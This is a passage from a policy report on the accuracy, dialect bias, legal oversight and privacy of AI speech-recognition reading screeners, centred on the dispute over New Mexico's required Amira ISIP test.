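For 50 words and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The study then needs about 13,000 words from each group, which means about 260 children instead of 44. Longer passages hardly help:

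| Correct words per child | Children needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 420 |
| 50 | 260 |
| 100 | 240 |
| 200 | 230 |

A study that reports hundreds of thousands of words may be much less precise than it looks if the words come from few children. Detecting a difference of one percentage point (6% against 5%) would require about 960 children per group.

False acceptances are harder to study because children misread fewer words than they read correctly. If each of the 260 children misread three words, and the correlation between a child's misread words were again 0.1, the study could detect a difference between false acceptance rates of about 27% in one group and 20% in the other, but not a much smaller difference.

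The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was small. With 260 children per group and equal false rejection rates of around 6%, the margin of error would be about ±1.4 percentage points. With 50 children per group, it would be about ±3.2 points, so a serious penalty could go undetected.

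The scoring is feasible, since two raters who each spend ten minutes per recording would need about 170 hours in total for 520 children. Finding the children would take longer. In the Georgia collection that Johnson and colleagues studied, only 24 of 203 children had high dialect density. At that rate, researchers would have to measure the speech of about 2,200 children to find 260 such children.

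## Who checks the claims: testing standards, state approvals and the New Mexico dispute

No federal law requires a developer to run such a study before a state mandates its screener. The organizations that wrote the professional standards call for much of the same evidence but cannot enforce those standards, and official reviewers rely mostly on data that developers supply.

### What the professional standards ask for

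Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a developer should name every intended use of a score and give evidence for each. New Mexico uses the Amira ISIP reading test for several purposes. In *School Year 2025–2026 Assessment & Accountability Program Requirements*, the state's education secretary, Padilla (2025), told schools to give the test three times a year from kindergarten to second grade, and monthly to children who were not yet proficient. The memorandum also lists it as a Spanish dyslexia screener. For screening, the developer needs to show that the test finds children who later struggle. For monthly monitoring, the developer needs to show that it can detect a small change in one child's reading.

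If credible evidence suggests that scores may mean something different for a subgroup, the *Standards* make the developer, the user or both responsible for examining validity for that subgroup. The research on speech recognition and dialect is evidence of this kind, so a developer who follows the *Standards* would report results by dialect as well as by race and English-learner status. The *Standards* also call for developers to document the theory and data behind automated scoring algorithms. *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022), from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, applies similar principles to computerised tests.

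Neither document is law, though a statute or contract can make such standards binding. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal school law, requires states' yearly reading tests to meet nationally recognised testing standards, but those tests start in third grade, so the rule doesn't cover screeners for younger children. The U.S. Education Department's August 2026 guidance on classroom technology is also non-binding, according to *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026). The guidance suggests questions for schools to ask, such as what learning problem a tool solves.

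### Ratings and state approvals

The National Center on Intensive Intervention publishes some of the best-known American ratings of screening tests. Developers voluntarily submit their tests and data, and outside experts rate the evidence for accuracy, reliability and validity. The experts review the studies without rescoring children's recordings. The center's chart also shows whether the developer has tested for bias, but the center does not require results by dialect. A test can therefore earn the top rating even if nobody has checked it on children with high dialect density.

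States that approve screeners also often rely on the developer's application. California's expert panel, for example, chose from the applications it received and approved Amira's test, ROAR and two others in December 2024.

Ortiz (2026), in *AI in K-12 Education*, told the New Mexico legislature's education committee that it was unclear how the state's education department had vetted the test or whom it had consulted. The state had no student privacy requirements specific to AI, and no purchasing standards or formal evaluation process for AI tools. The policy brief's summary of the test, based on information from the department, reports 96% agreement with human raters, the same figure as in the company's manual for New Mexico. The summary does not break this figure down by group.

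Approvals can also make evidence look more independent than it is. Amira Learning says in its white paper that its test is on state-approved lists, but an approval based on a company's own data adds no evidence of accuracy. The Texas comparison, in which human scorers marked children's readings, provides more evidence, although the company published the results itself.

Outside auditors examine Amira Learning mainly for security. According to the company's *User Manual New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess & Amira Evaluar*, independent accountants check its security, availability and confidentiality under a common auditing framework called SOC 2. SOC 2 has an optional category for whether a system processes data correctly, but the company does not list it among those its audit covers. The company's model contract lets a district audit security and privacy once a year, and again after unauthorised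 access to its data, but does not mention a right to audit scoring. A district that wants recordings re-scored would need to add that right to the contract.

### Legal duties in the United States

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act comes closest to requiring validity. When a school evaluates whether a child has a disability, it must use each test only for purposes the test is valid and reliable for. It must also choose tests that do not discriminate by race or culture, and it may not rely on a single measure. The law does not count screening to plan a child's teaching as an evaluation, so these duties do not apply when a screening test flags a child's reading, unless the school later uses the score to decide whether the child is eligible for special education.

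Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race or national origin. Since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, families have been able to sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, so they could not sue over a recognition error that nobody intended. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended effects.

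Companies must also be able to support their advertising claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The agency said the software was 53% accurate on general text when tested. The FTC could take similar action against a reading company, but such cases come after schools have bought the product.

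The privacy duties are more specific. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records. It also lets a school share those records with a contractor without parental consent if the contractor does work the school would otherwise do itself and remains under the school's control. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that collect data from children under 13. Its rules count a recording of a child's voice as personal information, whether or not the company can use it to identify the speaker. Amendments with a compliance deadline of April 2026 bar companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

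State laws on AI in education are changing quickly, and Ortiz counted 24 states that had enacted laws or resolutions by May 2026. The brief describes Idaho's as apparently the most comprehensive, and it includes rules on buying AI tools. Idaho is also the only state besides New Mexico that requires Amira for assessment.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it evaluates learning outcomes or assesses what level of education a person should receive. A reading test used to guide a child's teaching would probably qualify. The supplier must check the data for bias, document the system's accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Suppliers of educational software can usually assess their own compliance, so the law does not guarantee that an outsider will re-score any recordings.

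These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for education and similar uses. Whether they bind a supplier today depends on that amendment.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This restriction would not normally cover a flag that a teacher reviews before acting, but it might cover one that automatically placed a child in a separate class.

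### How the New Mexico dispute developed

Amira Learning merged in mid-2024 with Istation, whose test New Mexico schools already used. Padilla's April 2025 memorandum made the new combined test compulsory for 2025–26 and gave parents no right to opt out of required state tests.

Lawmakers and families raised concerns at a hearing in April 2026, and Ortiz's brief followed in May. The New Mexico Legislative Education Study Committee's agenda for 15 July listed the company's chief executive and a state assessment manager.

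Two districts then stopped using the test (Robbins, 2026, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*). Santa Fe announced its pause on 30 July and planned to use i-Ready, a test that does not record voices, if the state gave no guidance by mid-August. Los Alamos chose DIBELS, which a teacher gives in person. Albuquerque, the largest district, continued with Amira but had decided by late August to record less and delete more (KUNM, 2026, *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes*). Las Cruces had received written confirmation that its earlier recordings had been deleted (Willis, 2026, *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future*).

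In the last week of August, 35 lawmakers from both parties wrote to Padilla. They warned that training on children's voices can change a system's behaviour, "a process often referred to as model drift" (Romero, 2026, *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*). *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reports that the company disputed the concerns about model drift and student data.

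Districts may now use another test with the state's approval. By 1 September, 18 of the state's 89 districts and 100 charter schools had done so. The department was also inviting proposals for future reading and mathematics tests, which it would judge partly on technical quality and privacy.

In November the department proposed a student data rule. It would allow some AI training and would not apply to existing contracts, according to Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*. The rule would therefore do little about the present dispute unless the state or the districts renegotiated those contracts.

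### Complaints about privacy

Most of the complaints were about privacy. Parents in Santa Fe objected that the company was saving children's voices to train commercial software. Los Alamos's superintendent asked where the recordings were stored, for how long, and who could hear them. The lawmakers wanted the state to get parents' consent before collecting any data.

In its manual, the company says it encrypts recordings, stores them on Amazon's servers and separates them from names and other direct identifiers. It also says it makes no voiceprints, which are voice profiles that can identify a speaker. The education department likewise says the recordings are not voiceprints. Whether they are matters under laws on biometric data, but does not determine how long the company should keep the recordings or what it may do with them.

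The parents had good reason to ask about training, because under Amira Learning's model contract, the district consents to the company using student data to train its own speech recognition and reading-assessment models. The company says it trains only on de-identified data, can exclude a district's data where law or district policy requires, and does not sell student data or use it for advertising.

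The company promises in its manual to erase recordings at a district's request, but the model contract exempts de-identified data from deletion, and the company stores all its recordings in de-identified form. A district that wants its recordings erased should therefore have that requirement written into the contract. Teachers can replay a particular child's recordings, so the system must keep some link between child and recording, which means the de-identified recordings are not anonymous.

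### Complaints about accuracy

Los Alamos cited accuracy as one reason for pausing, and board members and parents in Las Cruces questioned the test's reliability. The lawmakers asked how anyone would know that the software was still accurate after training on new data.

The department's spokesperson replied that the test is not a chatbot, a large language model or any other generative AI, and that it does not make teaching decisions. This addresses a common worry about classroom AI, but it does not answer the lawmakers' question, because retraining can change any speech-scoring model.

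Supporters point to the test's results. In an October 2026 opinion article, *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap cites state figures in which the test flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under an earlier computer-based screener. Casap attributes the earlier excess largely to children whose first language was not English, and notes that the new rate is close to national estimates of dyslexia. But neither the overall rate nor the drop in flags for English learners shows whether the test flagged the right children.

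### Why a model update can invalidate earlier evidence

The lawmakers used "model drift" to mean a change in the model after new training. Engineers more often use it when the model stays the same but its accuracy falls because the children, microphones or classrooms have changed. Recording a child does not alter the software, but retraining does, and the company's manual describes "continuous model refinement" based on feedback from experts and teachers.

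Evidence of accuracy applies only to the version of the software that researchers tested. A new version can be more accurate on average but less accurate for a small group. In this invented example, one child in ten speaks a dialect and the software accepts no misread words.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words rejected, most children | 5% | 4% |
| Correct words rejected, dialect speakers | 5% | 9% |
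| Average for all children | 5% | 4.5% |
| Score of a dialect speaker who reads 60 words correctly per minute | 57 | 54.6 |

A developer who looked only at the average would release the new version as an improvement.

An update can also make new scores hard to compare with the norms and with a child's earlier scores. In Hasbrouck and Tindal's norms, the median second grader gains 16 words per minute between winter and spring, or about 4 a month. An update that raised every score by 4 words per minute would therefore look like a month's progress, even if no child's reading had changed. It would also lower the share of children below a fixed cut score from 20% to about 16%, given the standard deviation of 27 that NWEA found for second graders.

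New Mexico made a much larger change in 2025, when the revised test added eight tasks, including reading passages aloud and rapid naming. Minutes from the New Mexico Legislature describe longitudinal results that include Amira ISIP, "previously known as Istation". Albuquerque officials credited the program when 34% of first graders and 39% of second graders were proficient in reading, the highest scores since at least 2021. Those gains may be real, but the new test could also have been easier or scored differently. To find out, the state would need a linking study in which the same children take both versions.

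### Re-testing after an update

The most direct way to test an update is to score a fixed set of recordings with both the old and new versions. The set should cover beginners, dialect speakers and every task, and include marks from human raters who know the children's dialects. The developer must never train on these recordings, because the software could then do well on them without improving for other children.

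Using the same recordings makes the comparison far more precise. Suppose the set contains 200 second graders from one group, and the change in a child's score between versions has a standard deviation of 4 words per minute. The margin of error for the average change is

1.96 × 4 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.6 words per minute

If the district instead compared 200 children tested this year with a different 200 tested last year, the margin would be

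1.96 × 27 × √(2 ÷ 200) ≈ 5.3 words per minute

The second comparison could easily miss a change that moved many children across the cut score.

The developer should compare average scores, false rejections, false acceptances and flags for each group. If the set includes children who have since taken another reading test, the developer can also recalculate how well the new version predicts later difficulty, without waiting another year.

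A fixed set of recordings cannot detect drift caused by new microphones or a changing population, so a district also needs a fresh sample each year. Keeping the same software version throughout a school year would at least prevent an update from looking like student progress. The EU's AI Act has a related rule that requires a new compliance assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

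### Deleting recordings or keeping them for audit

Every stored recording is a privacy risk because a breach can expose any recording a company has not deleted. GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026) describes an order against a school software company after a breach that involved the personal data of 10.1 million students.

But without the recording, nobody can check whether "col'" was a reading of "cold" or "coal". Teachers also lose the ability to review and modify scores using Amira's recordings, which the Iowa Department of Education (2025) says they can do. Parents lose access too. According to Amira Learning's privacy sheet on the Idaho education department's website, families can listen to their child's recordings. Under FERPA, a school may not destroy a record while a parent's request to inspect it is pending.

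New Mexico districts can now choose when to delete recordings, and each choice allows different checks.

| When recordings are deleted | What people can still check |
|---|---|
| Never saved | Scores only, unless a teacher also marks the reading live |
| Daily | An odd score that a teacher notices the same day |
| Weekly | Children near the cut score, if someone listens within the week |
| End of the school year | Fall recordings after a midyear update, or against spring results |

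Early deletion may also interfere with the company's own checks. Its staff review some sessions that the software cannot score, and a result can take up to 72 hours. If a district deletes recordings daily, some may be gone before staff can review them.

One compromise is to delete most recordings soon after teachers have had time to question the scores, and to keep a small audit sample with parents' consent. The study described in the previous section would need about 260 children in each of two groups, which is less than nine hours of audio at one minute per child. A university or state agency could hold the sample and let the company run new versions of its scoring software on it without copying the recordings.

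Consent to an audit should be separate from consent to train commercial models. Some parents may be willing to help check the software but not to help build it, and combining the two requests would probably reduce the number who agree. The organisers would also have to compare the families who agree with those who refuse, because an audit that attracted few dialect speakers would miss the children it most needs to include.

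The audit sample needs more information about each child than is ordinarily stored. Without the child's age, dialect density or reading level, the auditor cannot tell whether errors differ between groups. The auditor could store these details under a code and keep names in a separate file. The AI Act similarly lets suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

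A district that refuses all recording can have a second adult score a random sample of children live. This would show whether the software's average scores differ from human averages in any large group. Without recordings, though, nobody could replay a disputed word or test next year's software on this year's readings.

Another option is to delete the audio but keep the software's word-by-word marks, confidence scores and version number. These records would show when rejection rates changed and for which words, but not whether children had read the rejected words correctly.
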